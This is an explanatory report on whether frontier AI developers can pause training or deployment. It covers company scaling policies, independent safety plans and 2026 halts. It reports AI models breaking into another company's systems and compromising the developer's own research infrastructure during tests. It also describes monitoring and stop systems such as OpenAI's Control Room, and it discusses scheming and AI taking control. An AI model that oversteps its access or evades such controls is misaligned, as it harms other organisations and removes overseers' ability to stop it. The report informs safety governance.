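# Whether a frontier AI developer could pause training or deployment

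## What pausing means for an AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. These companies sell access to finished models and use unreleased ones in their own work. Some researchers, and some of the companies' own leaders, think a developer may one day have to stop part of this work because a model has become too dangerous to train, test or sell. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, proposes that a developer pause "certain research and development activities" each time a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers pause related work when they learn of the result. The choice of activities matters a great deal, because a developer does many things at once and can stop one while continuing the others.

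Events in 2026 showed how loosely people use the word "pause". When OpenAI slowed its work in August, Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in TIME that the company had "paused frontier training efforts". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold, while smaller runs continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies". In September Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote of a "double-pause" at OpenAI. One was a voluntary safety slowdown that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked of arranging with rivals. The other was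 a stop to new sign-ups for a $200 subscription, which was due to a shortage of computing power and unrelated to safety. A usable definition has to be stricter: a pause is a deliberate, temporary stop to a named activity.

### One model, from pretraining to release

Pretraining is the long, costly first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a very large dataset. It produces a base model, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes as "knowledge without behavior." A base model holds a great deal of information but can do almost nothing with it on command.

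The simplest way for a developer to pause pretraining is to delay the start of a run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Anthropic had moved the start of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its current models remained available as before, so customers would have noticed no change. Smaller research projects also continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. More than 100 staff moved to safety and security work. The public knows about the delay because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about it. A company can also halt a run that is under way and resume it later from a saved copy, but the chips then stand idle until the company assigns them to something else.

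After pretraining, the developer applies a group of techniques called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples so that its answers take the right form. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for success at tasks and penalises it for failure. *What Broke & Why* stresses that RL reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs. RL adds judgment over a long task, such as when to search again and when to stop. This judgment is much of what turns a base model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools.

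During RL, the model also runs code and uses tools, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI wrote in August that it had counted frontier RL runs among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Halting RL can therefore remove a present danger as well as a future one.

When a developer halts work on one class of models, most of its other work continues. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* drew attention to a chart that OpenAI published about its own restrictions. On 7 August, the company found preliminary evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical cyber-attack capabilities, and moved work on it into more secure environments. Over the following week, the share of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used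 for computing) going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline, so total use barely changed.

Developers alternate between post-training techniques and tests until a model meets their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for policymakers. Testing involves running the model, often with tools. In July, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test (Fortune, 2026). Pausing training but not testing would have left that danger in place. OpenAI therefore first paused inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. But a company that stops testing also loses the results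 it needs to decide when to resume, which may be why OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

A developer can also pause internal deployment, the use of a model by its own staff and systems, by cutting off their access. Internal deployment can go on for a long time before any release, or without one. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public got it. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had produced failures that its earlier tests had missed. The company withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

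Employees notice such a restriction immediately, but hardly anyone else can. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although many of the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally. They recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

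External deployment is the last stage, when customers or the public get the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. At the last review, the company can decide not to release the model, and customers lose nothing they already use. After release, it can take the model out of service, but customers notice the same day. In both cases training continues, and internal use can too.

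### Five acts under one word

In the press, "pause" can mean any of five acts: delaying a training run that has not begun, halting one in progress, restricting internal use of a model, holding back a release, or withdrawing a model already in service. These acts make quite different demands on a company, and success at one is weak evidence that it could manage the others.

A delay is the easiest of the five to carry out, because there is no process to interrupt or customer to disappoint, and staff and chips can go to other work. The developer does lose lead time. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur relays Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. A delay is also the hardest for outsiders to recognise, since companies reschedule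 large projects for many reasons.

Halting a run in progress requires speed. Staff have to detect the problem and be awake to respond, and the order has to reach every machine. A company that plans patiently may still be bad at this, and having an excellent emergency switch doesn't mean a company has ever postponed a profitable project.

A company that restricts internal use of its models loses productivity, and the loss grows as models do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days before it uses newly trained models that advance its capabilities to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days as a rule for the industry. The difference gives some indication of how much delay a company will accept when its competitors don't have to wait.

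A release hold costs the developer revenue, but the developer still has the finished model. The hold protects the public against misuse by customers but does little to prevent harm the model causes during tests or internal work. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, for example. A developer can also hold back one model while selling others. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 while an earlier Astra remained on the market. On 30 November, three weeks after announcing two new models, Anthropic disclosed that it had postponed the general release of some advanced models.

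Withdrawing a model would affect customers most. Businesses build models into their own products, so a developer that withdraws one breaks those products and needs an older model to offer in its place. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it operates) for anyone to download, it cannot withdraw the model.

### Authority, procedure and means

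Pause capability is a company's capacity to stop training or deployment and stay stopped. It requires someone with the authority to decide, a procedure that works, and the means to bear the cost for as long as the reason for stopping lasts. A company that lacks any one of these cannot sustain a pause.

People at more than one level of a company can have authority to pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. That process suits decisions such as whether to release a model next month. It would be far too slow if a model were attacking another company, so under the August post, on-call staff handle such cases. When monitoring software flags a likely breach of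 a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A company could easily let engineers stop a run for an afternoon without giving anyone below the chief executive the authority to keep it stopped for a quarter.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system for making stop orders take effect. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report, says that every research task has its own identifier, and that the software running the model must get permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. If someone has stopped the task, Control Room denies permission. A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room itself fails, all model requests are blocked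 until it returns. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's November post, adds that the control is part of the shared infrastructure, so research projects don't each have to write their own. These are OpenAI's figures, and no outsider has published a test of them. Because Control Room acts on a model's outputs, it suits RL, evaluations and agents, but a pretraining run, which mostly reads through a dataset, would presumably need a different switch.

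Restarting is also part of the procedure. After the July break-in, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume, and in mid-August a significant number had still not resumed.

Pausing requires an AI developer to give up some money and competitive position. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and it put the computing overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek trade-press article, reports that the company also said its halt put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards.

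The length of a halt matters more than any of these figures. OpenAI's RL pause in the summer lasted two weeks, a wider halt in September lasted 11 days, and Anthropic's delay will last at least six weeks. A large company can absorb interruptions of that size. Pausing "for as long as needed" is harder, because a company that stops for safety reasons cannot choose when the problem will be solved. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It is unclear whether investors would accept a second or third extension. Fortune noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing share listings at trillion-dollar valuations.

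### Able to stop, and willing to

A company's ability to pause is separate from its willingness to do so. A chief executive may sincerely want to stop but discover that the company cannot pay its suppliers while its products are off sale. Another may have all the means to pause in place and never use them.

One passage in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) mixes claims about the ability to pause and the willingness to do so. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", where "infeasible" is about ability and "undesirable" is about willingness. He adds in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ceased to believe it could build AI safely, "we would stop". He seems to be describing the whole field when he writes "infeasible", since one of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The parenthesis is about his own company, and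 it states an intent to stop without establishing whether Anthropic has the authority, procedure and means to do so.

A developer's conduct seldom shows whether it could have paused. If it keeps training a model after a warning, its leaders may have found the warning unconvincing, or nobody may have been sure who could order a pause. Someone may have given the order and half the machines kept running, or the finance department may have said the company would not survive the quarter. Outsiders would see the same thing in each case. The financial explanation is hard to judge even from inside the company. A company that would go bankrupt if it paused is unable to pause, whereas one that would lose its lead and part of its valuation is able but unwilling, and its executives have a strong incentive to say that it is unable.

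A company that does stop provides more evidence, but only that it could do that particular thing, for that long, under that pressure. OpenAI halted in July after discovering that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It could hardly have carried on as before, so the halt is weak evidence of whether it would stop because of a forecast of danger alone. Amodei said that Anthropic's delay was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one. That makes the delay better evidence of willingness, but it was a mild test of ability because there was no run to interrupt.

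Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a developer could maintain a pause. Independent safety plans describe what a company should be able to do, but they aren't binding. Company policies contain promises that the companies can rewrite. The halts and held releases of 2026 show what companies have actually done, though they were short and partial, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies. Decision rights and drills are the most direct evidence of how a pause would work, but companies disclose little about either. Financial figures could show how long a company might last during a pause, but the contracts behind them are mostly private.

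## What independent safety plans asked companies to be able to do

Researchers who do not run AI companies have published several plans for developing very powerful AI without a catastrophe. These plans can be used to judge companies only where they call for the ability to stop, and fewer do than one might expect. One research organisation wanted developers to be prepared to pause whenever their safeguards fell behind. Other plans would have governments hold back every developer at once, and one assumes that no company will accept more than a short delay.

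The plans differ most in how long a stop should last, from weeks to decades. A company could hardly pause for ten years by itself while competitors kept selling better models, so the plans with the longest stops also include treaties.

### Three months at most

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) for companies that would not pause for long. He imagines a company that expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, meaning roughly an AI that could replace one of its top researchers. The company will do whatever he recommends, except accept a delay of more than three months. He also assumes that nobody is willing to stop racing and that governments sign no major treaties. He calls these assumptions conservative. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but he wrote the plan in a personal capacity.

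He accordingly leaves pausing out of what he thinks a company must achieve at a minimum, which is to protect the model's weights from theft and to make sure that the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming (secretly working against the people who use it). He sorts his recommendations into two layers. The first, which he considers absolutely required, covers monitoring of what models do and how they reason, methods for limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could cause, better tests and strong security.

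Hobbhahn mentions pausing only in the second layer of his plan, in a passage on safety culture. He doubts that companies could build the culture he wants in two or three years, but he would still want leaders to agree on "what evidence they would need to see to pause any further development" and to actively look for that evidence.

He asks for a trigger for pausing, but does not say how long the pause should last, who should order it or how the company would pay for it. A trigger still has some value on its own. If leaders decide in advance which test results would require a pause, they don't have to argue about whether a result is bad enough while a finished model waits for release. He also wants companies to tell their own decision-makers, and ideally outside experts, what their red lines are, which would make the lines harder to change quietly.

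Two of his other recommendations are close to a pause, though he doesn't call them that. He wants companies to decide in advance what evidence of scheming would make them retrain or discard a model. Discarding a model costs more than holding back its release, because the developer has to train a replacement. He also wants companies to use their first AGIs largely for safety research. A company that did this would temporarily give up its fastest way of building a successor, and a competitor might not do the same.

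Hobbhahn admits that his plan is inconsistent. He asks companies to accept up to double the cost in normal uses, and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones, to keep models' reasoning readable. But a company that won't wait more than three months might refuse that too. The three months are his guess at what a company would tolerate, and he doesn't estimate how long the safety work would take.

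### Until the safeguards catch up

The clearest demand for an ability to pause came earlier, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals. A responsible scaling policy is a company's published rules linking model capabilities to required safeguards. METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities it could handle safely with its current safeguards, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up its models.

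A good policy, in METR's view, has five components:

- **Limits:** the observations about dangerous capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue scaling.
- **Protections:** the safeguards the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- **Evaluation:** the procedures for catching early signs that a model is approaching a limit.
- **Response:** what the developer does if a model passes a limit and the safeguards cannot quickly improve. METR asks whether it is "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved".
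- **Accountability:** how the developer makes sure that it keeps its commitments, and how others can check.

METR's minimum includes the ability to pause. METR doesn't say whether "prepared" means willing or able, but it also wants clear procedures to ensure that companies respond in time to contain the risk, and a company would need more than good intentions to have them.

METR works through the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer cannot reliably prevent users from getting this help, it has to refrain from deploying the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it has to secure them as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security is good enough. A developer would therefore need to be able to stop both deployment and development.

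Adequate safeguards for the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction or to automate AI research and so speed it up sharply, might depend on scientific advances that take a long and unpredictable time. METR suggests that a policy might commit the developer to an "indefinite pause" in that case. It does not discuss how a company would pay its staff and suppliers during the pause. METR allows an exception for a developer whose rivals are scaling dangerously, provided that the developer tells its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe.

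A pause of this kind depends on tests for dangerous abilities. METR acknowledged that the science of such testing was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constantly raising false alarms. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the company won't pause, however good its procedures are. If they raise too many false alarms, its leaders will learn to dismiss them.

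Supporters of a pause disagreed about whether it should wait for test results. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, whereas scaling policies offered a concrete one, under which a company may scale up only if its tests show that doing so is appropriate. METR was more cautious. That month it edited its page after readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, even if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. It described scaling policies as a first step that companies could take themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

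Under the proposal in *Coordinated Pausing*, a participating company may have to stop work because of another developer's test of a model it has never seen, at a time it did not choose. Its leaders could agree on their own red lines, as Hobbhahn wants, and still be unready for that.

### Years of slowdown by agreement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, looks mainly to governments to slow AI down. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China do this together. The group's announcement of *AI 2040* describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

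The plan includes both a slowdown and a later pause, and news reports described it differently. Semafor called it a temporary pause of frontier AI research. Axios' *First look* (2026) described the goal as a "verified slowdown", with development spread over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, describes the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them to licensed data centres, where each side can send auditors. Existing companies continue to train and sell models, but under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human minds. For some years, these models then run in heavily guarded data centres and work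 on how to make more powerful AI safe.

Alexander also explains why the group doesn't want the slowdown to last too long. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous model on hardware too modest to monitor. These considerations limit a useful slowdown to a decade or two.

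Under Plan A, a company has to obey the ceiling and let foreign auditors into its data centres, but it doesn't decide when to stop. It probably wouldn't need enormous cash reserves, since it could still sell its models and its competitors would face the same limit. A company could therefore be ready for Plan A but unable to stop on its own.

Kokotajlo has justified Plan A as a floor. According to Alexander, who also calls the plan a wish list, Kokotajlo means that anyone with another proposal should be able to show that it would lead to an outcome at least as good. That test is for politicians and their policies, and it has little to do with what one company should be able to do next month.

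The group's fallback, Plan B, is for use if the negotiations fail. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes that the group would turn to it only if China's leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence whatever happened. Development would then resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tried to slow China down. How long development could stay slow would depend on the American lead and how well those efforts worked.

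### A halt that could last decades

The AI Futures Project also includes a Plan S in its scenario. A member of the team, replying to a reader under the announcement, said that it "might even be better than Plan A". The group links to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as its model for Plan S, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the advance of AI capabilities, potentially for decades.

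The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The ban would affect developers immediately, because models such as DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, already exceed the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (standard AI chips that cost about $500,000 for the set in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Companies could keep running their existing models.

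Scher and colleagues also want to ban research on better algorithms for general AI, though they say such a ban would normally be a bad idea. Their reason is that continued research would gradually weaken a halt to large training runs. The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained today with about 243 times as much computation, or roughly 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

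Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once a model can cause catastrophic harm just by running, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more invasive measures. The halt would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. That might mean that safety research had a years-long record of solving the relevant problems and that there was established agreement that its methods worked. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

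Under the treaty, a frontier developer would have to rely for a long time on its existing models and on narrow, specialised products, and much of its research would be forbidden. The paper accepts that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and considers them justified. It also states that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. The treaty is weaker evidence than METR's proposal of what a company should already be able to do, because it depends on a government order to everyone. The paper estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain around six months, which helps explain why it doesn't direct its demand at individual companies.

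### How much time a wait would buy

An exchange at the end of November 2026 illustrated these differences. Amodei published an essay describing Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and its experiment with waiting 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones. Lifland replied the next day, calling the essay a step in the right direction and using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

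The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed for the industry would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The 14-day wait would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These figures are all medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and other forecasters might get quite different results.

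The last figure is so small because Anthropic's research would continue in the meantime. Scher and colleagues try to solve this problem by restricting research. A company that postpones its biggest run can still recover most of the lost time if its researchers keep working and its other chips keep running. The length of the delay therefore depends more on whether a company can stop using its best models to build the next ones than on whether it can postpone a large run.

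Lifland thinks Amodei believes a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small, though Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Lifland himself thinks very low risk requires "many years of slowdown". The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate Plan A or Plan S.

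Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what should trigger restrictions. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which is close to METR's 2023 idea. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies can spend on AI research, which would not require proof that a particular model is dangerous. Lifland thinks disputes over whether a model is dangerous are unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. He would still give governments the power to block training and deployment, because he trusts them more than companies to weigh the risks in the public interest.

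Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that Anthropic has six more generations of models to go before it can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so the promise would delay that point by less than three months. He calls this calculation optimistic because it assumes that nothing advances during the waits and that six generations really remain.

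His figure is several times larger than the delays in Lifland's model. The two estimates have different endpoints, but both delays are short. The same multiplication for a 60-to-90-day wait would give 12 to 18 months, compared with Lifland's maximum of five, so adding up the waits probably overstates the total delay.

Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger, a position known as SURA. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who is also alarmed about the technology, has argued against SURA. Häggström's proposal would require Anthropic to be able to give up building superintelligence altogether, which is far more than any company policy based on tests would require.

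Much of the disagreement about how long a pause should last is about how much of the safety work AI could do. Hobbhahn hopes that the first AGIs could compress a century of human safety research into less than a year. Plan A expects AIs as capable as the best human researchers to need years of closely guarded work. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI for this an irresponsible gamble, because early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem quickly and might be untrustworthy. A few months of delay at the right moment could be very valuable if Hobbhahn's hope is right, but if Scher and colleagues are right, the ability to pause for three months falls far short of what is needed.

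### Six requirements

The table lists what a company would need to meet the plans' demands on companies. Only METR comes close to making these minimum requirements. The finance requirement is an inference from the demand that a company stop until a problem is solved, since the company would have to be able to pay its bills until then.

| Requirement | What the company needs | Support in the plans |
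|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence, agreed in advance, that would make it stop | METR and Hobbhahn; Lifland would pause now, without waiting for a test |
| Authority | Someone entitled to order the stop and keep it in force | Implied by METR and Hobbhahn, who leave the decision to the company; Scher and colleagues give it to governments |
| Procedure | Steps that take effect in time, and some practice in using them | METR on timely responses; Lifland sees the 14-day wait as useful practice |
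| Duration | The ability to stay stopped until safeguards are good enough | METR, possibly indefinitely; Lifland, many years; Scher and colleagues, possibly decades; Hobbhahn assumes three months at most |
| Finance | Enough money to last for that time | Inferred from METR's open-ended duration |
| Outside check | People outside the company who can confirm that it has stopped | METR on verification by others; Lifland on evaluators with employee-like access; Scher and colleagues on inspectors |

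## What company policies promise about stopping

METR wanted every developer to publish the conditions under which it would stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published scaling policies, under different names. These policies are good evidence of which dangers a company's leaders had in mind and which activities they meant to stop. But they give little assurance that a stop would work, because a company can write an excellent threshold and then fail to notice that a model has crossed it.

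### The pledge made in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen AI companies, including all five of these developers, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, to publish a framework for staying below them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds.

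The Seoul pledge was voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds. It was still stricter than most of the policies the companies later wrote for themselves, because it covered development as well as deployment. In a progress report issued just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) described its framework as a living document that guides the safe deployment of its most advanced models. That description omits development, although the framework also contained rules about it.

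Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, came closest to the wording of the Seoul commitments. Under it, Meta would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a catastrophe, such as a major biological attack, if it could not reduce the risk in the planned release. Only a small number of experts would keep access. If a model gave significant help towards a catastrophe without making it possible, Meta would not release it, but a research team could keep working to reduce the risk.

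Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. If a model reached the company's warning thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the company would "put on hold further deployment or development" or introduce additional protocols, which left it a way to continue. The main check in the September 2025 version is a review of a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. A model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels needs this review before external release. Models that could greatly speed up AI research also need it before large-scale internal use. The review does not apply to training, so a run can continue while staff prepare the case.

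xAI chose a numerical test. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, which are requests for help with things like chemical or biological weapons. The number is refreshingly easy to check. But it measures how often a model refuses, so a very dangerous model that refuses reliably would pass. xAI also wrote that it would temporarily shut down a system if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

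The table compares the stop provisions and gives the date of each version, because companies often revise these policies. Anthropic has two rows because its February 2026 rewrite made its duty to delay depend on its lead over competitors. OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more dangerous Critical.

| Policy | What triggers a stop | What stops | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
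| Anthropic, May 2025 | A model reaches a capability threshold before the required safeguards are ready | Training of comparable or stronger models; release; if necessary, models already in service | The required safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and has a significant lead | Development and deployment, as needed | Anthropic has the argument, or no longer has the lead |
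| OpenAI, April 2025 | High capability | Release, for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities; large-scale internal use, for cyber | Leadership accepts that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical capability | Further development | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | External release; large-scale internal use, for AI research capabilities | A governance body finds the safety case adequate |
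| Meta, February 2025 | Critical risk that Meta cannot mitigate | Development, with access limited to a few experts | Mitigations lower the risk |
| Meta, February 2025 | High risk | Release | Mitigations lower the risk to moderate |
| xAI, August 2025 | A model answers too many restricted queries, or a running system makes catastrophe materially more likely | Release; the running system | The model meets the limit, or xAI finds a more targeted response |

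Under every policy in the table, the company decides when a stop ends. No policy sets a minimum length for a stop or requires an outsider to agree before work resumes. Only the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta policies explicitly include a stop to development similar to the Seoul pledge, and Anthropic's is now conditional.

### Anthropic's promise to plan for a pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, adapted from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. A model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse would be at level 3 and need much better security and protection against misuse. Anthropic promised to test for warning signs during training each time effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold.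 It also promised that if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would pause scaling or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

In the first version, Anthropic also promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary, or to support a long delay between training and release. None of the other four companies made a comparable promise in the policies above. Anthropic's is the only promise that bears directly on the need for funding implied by METR's open-ended pause.

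The pause Anthropic had in mind was fairly limited, however. Its partners would keep access to models that had already passed their tests, so revenue would continue while the company built the missing safeguards. Anthropic didn't say how many months its finances should be able to cover, or how outsiders could check this, so a company with either three months or three years of spare cash could have claimed to be keeping the promise.

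Anthropic dropped the sentence about finances in version 2.0, published in October 2024, but kept the duty to pause training. It also made its promises about how to pause more specific, committing to develop internal procedures that included exercises. For the next 16 months, it was publicly committed to stopping under certain conditions but not to being able to afford it. It may have kept planning for a pause privately, but outsiders could not tell from the policies.

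Version 2.0 also set out responses if a model crossed a threshold too early. Anthropic would first try temporary measures that gave similar protection. If these were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and offer customers a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It expected to need these stronger steps only rarely. It would also monitor new models during pretraining and pause training if one became as capable as a model that required security Anthropic did not yet have in place.

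Anthropic reached the next level without a pause. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of the policy had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a determined and skilled employee is extremely hard to stop. But it also shows that a company whose safeguards are not ready can avoid a pause by changing the standard instead of improving the safeguards.

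Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published safety goals with target dates, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives those it has completed or changed. One goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) that at least matched the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported completing this on 6 October, almost three months early. The archive lets readers see what a goal used to be. Anthropic gave a deadline and a level of confidence for the jailbreak goal, but did not promise to stop anything if it missed it.

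Anthropic delayed pretraining for six weeks. Mathur reports that the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models, and wanted more time to protect its weights and improve alignment (making models behave as intended). The delay didn't result from a model crossing a published threshold. A company can therefore stop when its policy doesn't require it to, and it can also amend a policy that would require it to stop.

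### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Before revising it in April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The revision removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in how it did the work. It also let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

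The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. All three could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI rates a capability High if it significantly increases the risk of such harm by existing routes, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

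In biology, for instance, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate the discovery of useful vulnerabilities. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

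A High model needs appropriate security while OpenAI is developing it, but the main test comes before deployment. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI intends to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI's policy at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

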